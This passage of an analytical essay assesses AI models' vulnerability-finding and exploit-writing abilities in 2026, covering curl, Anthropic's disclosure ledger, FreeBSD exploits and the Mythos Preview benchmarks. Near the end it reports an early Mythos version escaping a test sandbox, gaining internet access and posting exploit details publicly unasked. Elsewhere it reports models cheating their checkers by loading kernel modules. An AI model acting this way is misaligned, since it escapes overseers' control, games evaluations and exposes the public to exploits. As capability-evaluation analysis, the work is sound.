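| January to mid-November 2026 | All, perhaps 290 | 81 (perhaps 28%) | About 43% plain bugs |

These shares can't be used to rank the tools. One success out of five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 70%, and a scanner can raise its share by reporting only high-confidence findings. Mythos Preview and AISLE's scanner had almost the same share, but AISLE's found six times as many vulnerabilities. A thorough audit can also have a low share. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and reported 22 issues. The maintainers were treating one as a confirmed vulnerability, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

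### Anthropic's public ledger

Counts across many projects are harder to interpret. The largest comes from Anthropic, which has used Mythos Preview and its other models to search open-source software since late 2025. Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
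| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those checked) |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that check | 3,225 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic also keeps a ledger with one entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. A week later, Patrick Garrity pointed out in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the ledger marked just 217 findings as fixed, and he called the numbers "damning". Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gave the rest of Garrity's breakdown: 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

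The 4,866 can't be assumed to be false alarms, because a real flaw can go unfixed while it waits for a maintainer to read the report, reproduce the problem, write a patch or publish it. About two weeks after the 45 reports reached curl, eleven of the problems maintainers had accepted as real still had no fix, even though curl has a full-time lead developer. Most of the 4,866 were also recent. VulnCheck's September count had only 2,096 findings in that category, so at least 2,770 were added in the following two months.

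Dividing 217 by all 37,966 findings is even more misleading, because Anthropic had not yet told any maintainer about nearly 33,000 of them. The 217 is also an undercount of repairs. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two sets of figures and notes that Anthropic's total of 629 includes patches from maintainers who never replied. It also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review with an advertisement for its own products.

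Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, but VulnCheck treated the duplicates as a sign that other people had found the same flaws first. These duplicates inflate the number of findings without making any of them false. A withdrawn entry may be a retraction, a match with a known issue or an entry that Anthropic edited and replaced.

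We also can't assume that unfixed reports are correct. Nobody outside Anthropic had checked the 3,225 reports that went straight to maintainers, and the company warns that they may contain false positives. The 94.2% figure covers only a sixth of the findings, chosen with priority for those that seemed most serious, so it may not hold for the rest. It also includes real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because nobody can normally reach the faulty code.

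VulnCheck doubted the 94.2% figure partly because of curl. When Garrity wrote, the maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 OSS Scanner reports they had published. The final count largely resolves the conflict, because 91% of the 45 reports identified a real problem but only 11% identified a vulnerability. If a security firm checks whether each bug is real and a maintainer checks whether an attacker could use it, the firm can approve most of a batch that the maintainer mostly rejects.

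The models' severity ratings were less reliable than their bug-finding. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, where the ledger listed ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Severity matters more than the number of findings when a company argues that a model is dangerous. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting two of them.

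### What hidden failures can and cannot explain

Much of the difference between the headlines and what curl's maintainers experienced arises because people publicise successes more than failures. When Anthropic launched its programme in April 2026, it announced thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but it did not publish the ledger until 22 May, so for six weeks outsiders could not tell how many findings had failed a check. In the first half of 2025, nineteen of every twenty reports to curl were not genuine finds, and someone who read only about the successes would have missed them.

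The curl project is unusually open, but its figures count reports, not attempts, so they cannot be used to calculate the success rate p for a single attempt.

Hidden failures cannot explain the 81 vulnerabilities of 2026, though. The maintainers confirmed those flaws, and leaving out failures does not increase the number of confirmed flaws. The end of the bounty cannot explain them either, because discouraging bad reports raises the share of reports that are genuine but not the number.

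Reports to curl rose from about two a week in early 2025 to about seven a week in 2026, while confirmed vulnerabilities rose from roughly one every two months to nearly eight a month. More attempts must explain part of the increase in confirmed vulnerabilities, but probably not all of it. Better models probably contributed. The best scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Better scanners and more skilled users probably contributed too, but curl's records don't show how much each contributed, because few reporters say which model they used. The rise was also spread over many months and several companies' tools, so it is poor evidence that one model had an ability its developer had failed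 to predict.

A confirmed zero-day exists however many attempts it took to find. Curl's users would have been just as exposed to an attacker who found the HTTP/2 flaw on the thousandth try as to one who found it on the first. The number of attempts affects how much the search costs and how many people can afford it.

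## Claude Opus 4.6 and the FreeBSD exploits, March 2026

Heelan published no exploit for the flaw that o3 found, and curl's maintainers mostly judged whether reported flaws were real, so neither case shows how well a model can exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which was already in public use by February 2026, and found that the model had almost no ability to exploit flaws on its own. On 29 March, about three weeks after Anthropic published its first figures, the security firm Calif had Claude write a working exploit for a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers and network equipment. The exploit lets an attacker take full control of a machine over a network.

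### What Anthropic measured

The test grew out of a project with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Anthropic then gave the model the flaws the company had reported to Mozilla and told it to write exploits for them. An automatic checker passed an exploit only if it read one file on the target machine and wrote another. The test used the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, without the browser's sandbox. Anthropic made several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, and two succeeded.

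In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported about 350 attempts and said they varied the hints to give the model its best chance. Two successes in 350 is a rate of 0.6%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07% to 2%. This is an average over dozens of flaws, so a model that often succeeded on one easy flaw and always failed on the hard ones could get the same score. Ben Asher and colleagues suspected that the flaw they described was easier to exploit than the others, partly because the model did not have to combine several exploits.

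Anthropic described the test in two incompatible ways on the same day. The announcement said it measured "the upper limits" of Claude's cyber skill, while Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that it had measured the model's "capability floor". The second description is accurate, because 350 attempts in one setup cannot show that a different setup would fail. The distinction mattered because Anthropic argued that the model's weakness at exploitation gave defenders the advantage, and said it would have to consider further safeguards if future models overcame that weakness. It did not expect the gap between finding and exploiting flaws to last long.

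*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported on 7 April that Opus 4.6 generally had a "near-0%" success rate at writing exploits on its own in Anthropic's internal tests. People usually quote this figure, which came out after Calif had published its exploit.

### The flaw

CVE-2026-4747 is a buffer overflow of the simplest kind in the code that FreeBSD's file server uses to check signed requests. It dates from 2008. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, the company's researcher Nicholas Carlini reported it on 19 March and attached working exploits. He told the maintainers that he felt uneasy because someone should have caught such a plain error years earlier.

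FreeBSD (2026) published its advisory and fixes for every supported version on 26 March. The flaw affects the kernel only on machines that have loaded an optional module. The advisory credits Carlini "using Claude" without naming the model. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a blog post hostile to Anthropic, reports that Carlini later confirmed by email that the model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not yet announced.

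One passage in the advisory says an attacker does not need to log in first, but the statement of impact refers to "an authenticated user". The developer's note on the fix (markj, 2026, *rpcsec_gss*) states that an unauthenticated user could run code through the flaw. Whether a login is required affects how the two exploits compare.

### Calif's 44 prompts

At 9:45 on the morning of 29 March, someone at Calif gave Claude a link to the advisory and asked it to build a test machine and trigger the flaw. By 5 p.m. Claude had produced a working exploit. Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell (CVE-2026-4747)* (2026) reports that Claude worked for about four hours and that the person was away from the keyboard for much of the day. The post does not give the version of Claude, which Carlini and colleagues later identified as Opus 4.6. A reader commented that Opus 4.6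 and Sonnet 4.6 had refused to write an exploit for the same flaw, so results with the public model also depended on whether its safeguards blocked the request.

Calif published all 44 prompts with their typos left in. The first ten are mostly about the test machine, and most of the last fourteen are about tidying the exploit and writing it up. The twenty in between contain most of the steering. Some gave Claude almost no information ("i want a shell"). In others, the person told Claude that FreeBSD's kernel addresses were predictable and told it to work in stages, checking each one with a debugger. When Claude reported being stuck, the person asked how it was searching. The person also rejected two plans that required prior access to the target, and objected when Claude proposed changing one of the server's default settings.

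The most valuable prompt was probably the fifteenth, in which a person pointed Claude to another remote FreeBSD exploit in a nearby folder and suggested reading it to see how it opened a command prompt with full privileges. In a longer version of the post, Ryan A. (2026) called the move from the kernel to an ordinary program the deepest technical challenge. The earlier exploit had already solved at least part of that problem. Claude had probably written that exploit for Calif during a wider audit that month, since the exploits from that audit open a command prompt in the same way. Even so, a person had to remember the file and see that it was relevant.

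Calif lists six problems that Claude solved. It built a realistic test network and found a way to deliver an attack too large for one message. It kept the server running between messages and used crash records to correct a mistake in its calculations. It also started an ordinary program from inside the kernel and traced a crash to settings left behind by its earlier debugging. Much of this work was diagnosis, which o3 could not have done in Heelan's experiment because it had no way to run code.

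FreeBSD was easier to exploit than most modern systems. It does not randomise where its kernel sits in memory. The faulty function also had no stack canary, a secret value placed beside a buffer so that the system can detect an overflow before it does harm. FreeBSD's kernel adds canaries only to functions with certain types of buffer. Another reader of Calif's post compared the task to exploit development in the 1990s, which is a fair objection to the firm's claim that AI had crossed a line previously reserved for humans. But FreeBSD ships without these protections, so Calif's exploit worked against the software as people install it, whereas Anthropic had removed Firefox's protections for its test.

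### Anthropic's reply

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged Calif's result in a parenthesis. They wrote that Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaw but that this had "required human guidance", while Mythos Preview had needed none. In their account, Mythos Preview received FreeBSD's source code and a request to find flaws and write exploits for them. It went through hundreds of files over several hours and returned a finished exploit.

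Mythos Preview also solved a harder version of the problem. Its exploit works for anyone who can reach the server, if a common file-sharing option is on. Calif's exploit needs a valid Kerberos ticket, so the attacker must already have an account. Ryan A. wrote that reaching the flaw requires such a ticket, but Mythos Preview's exploit reaches it without one. The person at Calif asked twice why the Kerberos server was necessary, but Calif's finished exploit still depended on it.

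flyingpenguin objected that "fully autonomously" overstates what Mythos Preview did. By Carlini's emailed account, he had written one scaffold for finding flaws and another for exploiting them, adapted both from Linux to FreeBSD and started each one. Carlini and colleagues mention only one scaffold with an extra instruction, so the two descriptions don't quite match. Either way, a person chose the operating system and built the tools, but nobody corrected the model while it worked. That is still a real difference from the Calif session. The post also argues that finding this flaw was nothing special, because small models later recognised it when shown the faulty function.

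The weaker part of Anthropic's reply is its claim that human guidance was "required". Opus 4.6 succeeded with guidance in Calif's session, but nobody has published a run of the model on this flaw without it, so the published evidence doesn't show that the model would have failed alone.

### Calif's wider audit

In *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three*, published on 6 August, Calif described a broader search of FreeBSD that it had started in March. Calif used a single prompt to ask Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting its models run commands and edit files, to look for remotely exploitable flaws in the kernel's network code. The prompt named several areas to cover but no suspected flaw. More than 25 agents running Claude Sonnet, a smaller model, read more than 35 source files, and Opus 4.6 checked their reports. The search ended with 39 "confirmed" findings.

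That number apparently counts what Opus confirmed, which is a lower standard than a maintainer's agreement. Calif's *An AI audit of FreeBSD* says that by late May the firm had reported 15 kernel bugs in total, some from later work on areas FreeBSD's developers had suggested. So at most 15 of the 39 findings could have reached FreeBSD by then. Calif sends maintainers only the flaws it considers high or critical, and it does not say what became of the other findings. It is also unclear whether Claude found all 15 bugs, since the firm thanks both OpenAI and Anthropic for computing credit.

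Three of the 39 became working remote exploits, each of which gives full control of the target. All three attack one module, which lets a pair of storage servers copy each other's state so that one can take over if the other fails. The module requires no password and treats anything that connects to it as the partner server. FreeBSD's developers decided not to rewrite it, because they expect people to connect the two servers over a private link. They added a warning to the manual instead, and Calif called this reasonable.

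The curl maintainers had rejected three of Mythos Preview's findings because they described documented limitations, and by that standard the three FreeBSD discoveries are less impressive than "remote exploit" suggests. They are better evidence of Claude's ability to exploit flaws than of its ability to find them. Calif says that one of the flaws allowed only clumsy changes to memory and that another took much longer than the rest, yet Claude produced working exploits for both. The firm also published the prompts for these exploits so that readers could judge how much people had steered Claude.

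### Praetorian's account of the same model

Another security firm, Praetorian, had used Opus 4.6 on FreeBSD in February, before Anthropic published its Firefox results. Praetorian's *FreeBSoD* (2026) describes a side project by Adam Crosser on a subscription costing about $100 a month. The model wrote search rules based on past FreeBSD flaws, and these flagged thousands of suspicious places in the code. It then tested the candidates on a version of FreeBSD that detects memory errors, which left about eight real flaws. FreeBSD fixed one within a day of receiving the report but had not yet fixed the others when Crosser wrote, so outsiders cannot check them.

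In the second part of Praetorian's *FreeBSoD*, Crosser turned some of these flaws into two exploits over a weekend. Both escape from a FreeBSD "jail", a closed-off area meant to contain even a user with full privileges inside it. He first asked the model for a complete exploit in one go, but the result always had several faults at once, and neither he nor the model could tell which to fix first. He then split the work into levels, each adding one new element to something that already worked, and the model did much better.

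This is the closest thing to a published test of Opus 4.6 exploiting FreeBSD without guidance, and its result is consistent with Anthropic's low figure, though Crosser doesn't say how many attempts failed. He wrote that he "wouldn't trust the model to one-shot a kernel exploit". He also had to stop it from cheating. When it could not find some code it needed in the kernel, it put that code in a new kernel module and tried to load it, which no attacker inside a jail could do. Anthropic had the same problem in its Firefox test, where Ben Asher and colleagues had to strengthen the automatic checker several times.

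But the model did more than routine work. Praetorian credits it with working out how FreeBSD allocates memory and proposing part of the plan for the second exploit. Crosser estimated that the project would have taken one or two weeks without the model.

Praetorian says that FreeBSD randomises kernel addresses and that both jail escapes had to overcome this, but Calif and Carlini et al. both say that FreeBSD does not randomise them. If they are right, part of each jail escape was unnecessary. The first escape still had to get past a stack canary, which Calif's exploit for CVE-2026-4747 did not have to do.

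### Working alone and working with an expert

| Model and target | What the model received | Help during the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, dozens of Firefox flaws | The flaws, varied hints, an automatic checker | None | 2 successes in about 350 attempts |
| Opus 4.6, CVE-2026-4747 | The public advisory, an earlier exploit | Most of the 44 prompts | Working exploit for an attacker with an account |
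| Opus 4.6, FreeBSD jails | Flaws already found, tasks split into levels | Occasional correction over a weekend | 2 working exploits |
| Mythos Preview, CVE-2026-4747 | FreeBSD's source code, a scaffold | None | Working exploit that needs no account |

The same model can have a near-0% success rate alone and still produce a working exploit with help. Suppose an exploit involves six problems, like the ones Claude solved for Calif, and the model solves each on half of its tries. With one try at each, it finishes less than 2% of the time. Now suppose someone notices each failure and has the model try again, for up to five tries per problem. The chance of solving any one problem rises to about 97%, and the chance of finishing to about 83%. The 50% is invented, and real failures are not independent, but the example shows how much a person can add just by recognising failure. Crosser's levels and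 many of Calif's prompts served this purpose.

In *Observing Claude Opus 4.6 Converge on Browser Exploit Techniques Across Independent Research* (2026), security researcher Nathaniel Oh argued that the gap between the model working with a person and working alone is small. Oh had spent weeks on browser exploits with Opus 4.6 and recognised the same techniques in Anthropic's account of the model working alone. He concluded that his own contribution had been to say where to look. The similarity is good evidence of what the model tries but little evidence of how often it succeeds, because a model could choose the right plan in all of 350 attempts and still fail to carry it out in 348 of them.

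The written thresholds call for different measurements. OpenAI's Critical level concerns exploits made without human help, so the Firefox test is directly relevant and Calif's session hardly is. Google DeepMind's level depends on how much a model adds to the harm people can do, so Calif's guided result is the relevant one. Since attackers can guide a model just as Calif did, a threshold meant to prevent misuse should use expert-guided performance. Testing the model alone is useful for judging scale, because one expert can guide only a few sessions at a time, while an unattended model can work on thousands of flaws at once.

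Developers have good reasons to prefer testing the model alone. The result doesn't depend on who is using the model, and a computer can repeat the test hundreds of times. A guided test also needs a comparison with what the same person could do unaided. Crosser's estimate of one or two weeks is the only such figure for FreeBSD, and it is one expert's guess about his own work. Nobody gave the task to a novice, although some of Calif's prompts required no special knowledge. If a novice could have written the other prompts too, the session would be more worrying than an expert's success. A better scaffold could take over much of the error-checking, as Praetorian expected, so guided performance also gives some warning of what a model may soon do alone.

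Ben Asher and colleagues had warned on 6 March that motivated attackers working with language models would write exploits faster than before. Calif's exploit is therefore poor evidence that the model was unexpectedly capable. Elicitation explains it better, and it helped that the target had fewer defences.

### What nobody tested or counted

Nobody has published a run of an older model on CVE-2026-4747 with Calif's prompts. Ben Asher and colleagues tried five other Claude models on the Firefox flaws, and all five failed, while Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. But even if each model had 350 attempts, a two-to-none split between Opus 4.6 and any one of the others would occur by chance about half the time.

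No one has reported testing Opus 4.6 in the scaffold that Mythos Preview used to exploit FreeBSD. Anthropic had both models and the scaffold, so it could have run this test easily. A success would have undermined its claim that Opus 4.6 needed guidance, while repeated failure would have supported the claim and shown that the difference lay in the model.

The most important missing number is how many other targets Calif tried. Its 44 prompts document one successful session in full, but they do not show whether sessions on other flaws failed. The exploit appeared in a series whose aim, according to Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026), was to find "the most interesting security bugs and exploits". Calif certainly tried other published flaws at some point, since it mentions several more exploits that the AI had made, mostly from FreeBSD advisories, but it lists no failures.

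If Opus 4.6 succeeded at the Firefox rate of 0.6% on every target, with or without guidance, a firm that tried one flaw would have almost no chance of success, so a working exploit would be strong evidence that guidance or an easier target had greatly raised that rate. A firm that tried 100 flaws would have about a 44% chance of getting at least one exploit even if neither had helped. Calif probably did not run 100 four-hour sessions in the roughly seven weeks after the model's release, but only the firm knows how many it ran.

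## Claude Mythos Preview: what Anthropic expected and what it measured

The FreeBSD exploit was a single success against a lightly defended target. Anthropic also ran the same tests on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, with hundreds or thousands of attempts, and the gap between their results is the strongest evidence so far for a capability surprise. This time Anthropic found the ability itself, before any general release. On 7 April 2026, it gave the model only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing.

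### What Anthropic had written about Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that it could no longer track progress with its standard cyber benchmarks. In the system card for Opus 4.6, it reported that the model solved almost all of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, when given 30 attempts at each. The model also reproduced 66% of the known vulnerabilities in CyberGym on the first attempt. Anthropic's testers had also seen "signs of capabilities we expected to appear further in the future" in Opus 4.6.

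On 6 March Anthropic predicted that the gap between finding and exploiting flaws would soon close, and Ben Asher and colleagues called the two Firefox exploits "an important early warning sign". Mythos Preview closed much of the gap a month later, but Anthropic may already have known how well the model wrote exploits when it made the prediction. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states that staff had been using an early version since 24 February. The prediction also gave no date or success rate, so readers could not have known from it how large a jump to prepare for.

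Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these skills, which they attributed to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If that is right, leaving cyberattacks out of a model's training will not keep the model from learning them. Outsiders cannot check the claim, and "explicitly" does not rule out training on ordinary programming exercises, such as tracking down memory errors, that teach the same skills.

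Later models suggest that the choice of training does matter. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, rivalled Anthropic's strongest models on many tasks but was weaker at cyberattacks. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributed this weakness partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests. A model can therefore have strong general ability without being equally good at exploiting software flaws, at least when its developer tries to limit that skill.

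### Two models in the same tests

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic turned the Firefox experiment into a fixed test. The model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and made five attempts starting from each group, 250 in all. An attempt earned half marks for a controlled crash and full marks for running the attacker's code. As before, the test left out the browser's sandbox. Mythos Preview earned full marks 181 times and half marks 29 times. Opus 4.6 earned full marks in 0.8% of attempts, or two out of 250.

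Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two bugs, regardless of which crashes the model started from. When Anthropic removed those bugs and retested, the share of attempts that ended in a full exploit fell from 72% to about 4%, although Mythos Preview still got at least a controlled crash most of the time. Across both tests, it exploited four different bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one, a much smaller gap than the 181 to 2 count of successful attempts. Reliably exploiting the easiest bugs is dangerous because an attacker may need only one, but the 72% doesn't measure the share of Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview can exploit.

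A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better after Anthropic removed the two bugs. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that Sonnet recognised these bugs as the most promising but could not exploit them, and so neglected others that it could have used more successfully. If so, including more promising bugs in a test can lower a weaker model's score.

Anthropic also regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a collection of software set up for fuzzing. The model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input. Anthropic grades the worst crash from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced between 150 and 175 crashes at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and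 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had the same chance of reaching tier 5, a split as uneven as ten to none would occur about 0.2% of the time.

In April, Anthropic had no public exploit benchmark that was hard enough, but two appeared within weeks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for both. ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, contains 41 old flaws in V8 and leaves V8's own sandbox on. Each model gets the flawed version, the patch and 300 turns. Over six attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview ran its own code by exploiting 21 of the 41 flaws. In the same scaffold, no other model did this with any of them.

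ExploitGym tests models on 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. Several universities built it with help from researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the main test, the extra defences are off and the model has two hours. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Both also took control through other flaws, which raised the totals to 226 and 36. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code, so Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in roughly a quarter of the cases where this was possible.

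| Test | Conditions | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 known flaws to reproduce, one attempt each | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | 250 attempts, no browser sandbox | 2 exploits | 181 exploits |
| OSS-Fuzz | One run at each of about 7,000 entry points | No tier 5 results | 10 tier 5 results |
| ExploitBench | 41 V8 flaws, 300 turns, V8 sandbox on | 0 exploited | 21 exploited |
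| ExploitGym | 898 flaws, two hours, extra defences off | 15 exploited | 157 exploited |

A developer that had relied on two older benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, would have reported steady progress and missed the jump in working exploits. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench puzzle Anthropic gave it on every attempt, but Opus 4.6 had already come close to the maximum. CyberGym showed a gain of 16 percentage points.

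### What holding the setup fixed rules out

The two models had the same tools and limits in these comparisons, so a better scaffold or more attempts cannot explain the difference between them. Anthropic also counted the failures, so publishing only the successes cannot explain it either. Anthropic could still have chosen to publish only the tests that showed a jump, but outside researchers designed ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself in both, and the ExploitBench researchers then checked its transcripts.

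Memorisation may be a problem for the benchmarks that use old flaws. Carlini and colleagues noticed Mythos Preview citing published instructions when it exploited a few Linux vulnerabilities. The Firefox result is less likely to reflect memorisation, because the bugs came to light in early 2026 and Cheng and colleagues give 1 January 2026 as the latest knowledge cutoff among their models.

A fixed setup does not show the most the older model could have done. Calif had already used 44 prompts to get a FreeBSD exploit from Opus 4.6, and another model exploited none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws in the standard scaffold but two in a company's private one. A setup can also suit one model better than another. Newer models gain more from large token budgets, so the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview may widen or narrow as the budget changes. Elicitation could have narrowed the gap, but no published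 test has brought Opus 4.6 near Mythos Preview's level without human help.

The comparisons also leave open whether Anthropic had predicted a jump of this size.

### Whether anyone could have forecast the jump

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks their cyber skill by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over six months, the first rate implies growth of about 70% and the second about 140%. The estimated doubling time had fallen by two-fifths in three months, which was already a reason not to rely on it heavily.

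Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April, then "substantially" exceeded both trends. AISI could not say by how much, because its tasks were too easy. Only six take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, and also the sixth when AISI removed the limit. AISI did not know whether the two models were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend. It later described both as among the largest jumps it had observed since it began testing.

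Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index and draws a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The line would have reached a score like Mythos Preview's around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

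Nobody could have drawn that graph in March, because much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym and other tests that became available or got harder after Anthropic had trained the model. The choice of measure also matters. Anthropic's SCONE-bench measures how much money a model can steal, in simulation, from smart contracts, which are programs that hold funds on a blockchain. On 12 contracts that thieves had robbed in 2026, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. But the amount Anthropic's models stole had been doubling about every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5 the previous autumn, and Cheng and colleagues treat Mythos Preview as continuing that trend.

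Anthropic had better information than outsiders. It wrote that early signs during training pointed to "very strong general capabilities". Its index of general ability, built from hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, had been rising 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast in the latest period as before, depending on the starting point. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers, which it kept secret. Someone who knew about those advances might have expected a stronger model than usual, but would still have needed to work out how general progress would affect the model's ability to develop exploits.

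That last step is hard because an exploit fails if any part of it fails. Suppose an exploit takes 20 equally difficult, independent steps. For the overall success rate to rise from Opus 4.6's 0.8% to Mythos Preview's 72%, the success rate at each step would have to rise from about 79% to 98%. With only five steps, it would have to rise from 38% to 94%. Measuring success at each step would therefore have given some warning if there were many steps, but in either case the model must have become much more reliable. Partial results did give a hint in the Firefox test, where Opus 4.6 got at least a controlled crash in 15% of attempts and Sonnet 4.6 in only 4%.

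Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, described the model as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. That fits a single large jump better than a permanently faster trend, although two months is a short time to judge a trend.

Anthropic foresaw the direction of the change and perhaps its approximate date. But it published no forecast of the size, and neither its benchmarks nor public trends implied a change this large. This makes it a capability surprise in a limited sense, and a stronger case than o3 or Opus 4.6.

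### The outside testers had an earlier version

Before the April announcement, Anthropic gave AISI an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the checkpoint succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles. AISI also tested it on two cyber ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a person about 20 hours. The checkpoint was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It never completed Cooling Tower, which simulates the control systems of an industrial site.

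AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, up from none. With so few attempts, two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least this much by chance about 37% of the time on The Last Ones and about 21% of the time on Cooling Tower. But the newer checkpoint did better on both ranges, and Epoch AI found it much stronger overall, whereas the early one was about level with GPT-5.5.

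According to Epoch AI, Project Glasswing's members received the newer version on 7 April. In the system card of the same date, Anthropic wrote that failure on an industrial range limited how large the model's improvement could be. If AISI's later result is right, the version Anthropic was handing out could complete such a range. Anthropic warned that the outside results were a lower bound, but it gave the token limit as the reason and did not mention that training had continued.

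Testing only the final checkpoint would avoid this problem, but would leave outside testers little time before release. A compromise is to run the slow tests on an early checkpoint and use quick automated ones to confirm that the final model is no more capable. Anthropic took this approach when testing for biological weapons risk. It would have worked badly for cyber skill in April, because both checkpoints might have scored close to the maximum on the automated tests.

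Some risks also begin before release. Anthropic delayed internal use of the early model for a 24-hour review of its behaviour, the first time it had done so. In one test, a simulated user told a version in internal use to break out of a closed-off computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model built an exploit that gave it wide internet access, sent the message, and then posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first used them.

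### A clear jump in exploiting, a less certain one in finding

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws is much harder to measure. The number of discoveries did rise. Across 21 large organisations, newly published vulnerabilities rated high or critical were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May.

Those figures do not show how much better the model was, because Anthropic had also promised Project Glasswing's members up to $100 million in free use of its models. People who search far more code will find more flaws even if their tool has not improved. Anthropic's own searches also used many attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for just under $20,000. The run that found their most serious bug cost less than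 $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Separating the model's effect from that of the money spent would require giving an older model the same budget on the same code. The OSS-Fuzz test comes closest, since each model had one run at each entry point. Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many low-tier crashes as Opus 4.6, so it probably found flaws more often. In a version of the test that Anthropic reported in June, Mythos Preview caused a crash 77% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than Opus 4.6, did so 62% of the time. These gains are far smaller than the differences in working exploits.

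Members of Project Glasswing praised the model. Mozilla considered it as good as an elite security researcher, though the model found no new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the latest models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. These organisations had free credits from Anthropic and had started searching much harder for flaws, so their reports are weak evidence of the model's ability. Epoch AI contrasted the reports with the scan of curl that found one minor vulnerability, and with AISLE's claim that small public models could recognise several of Anthropic's showcase bugs.

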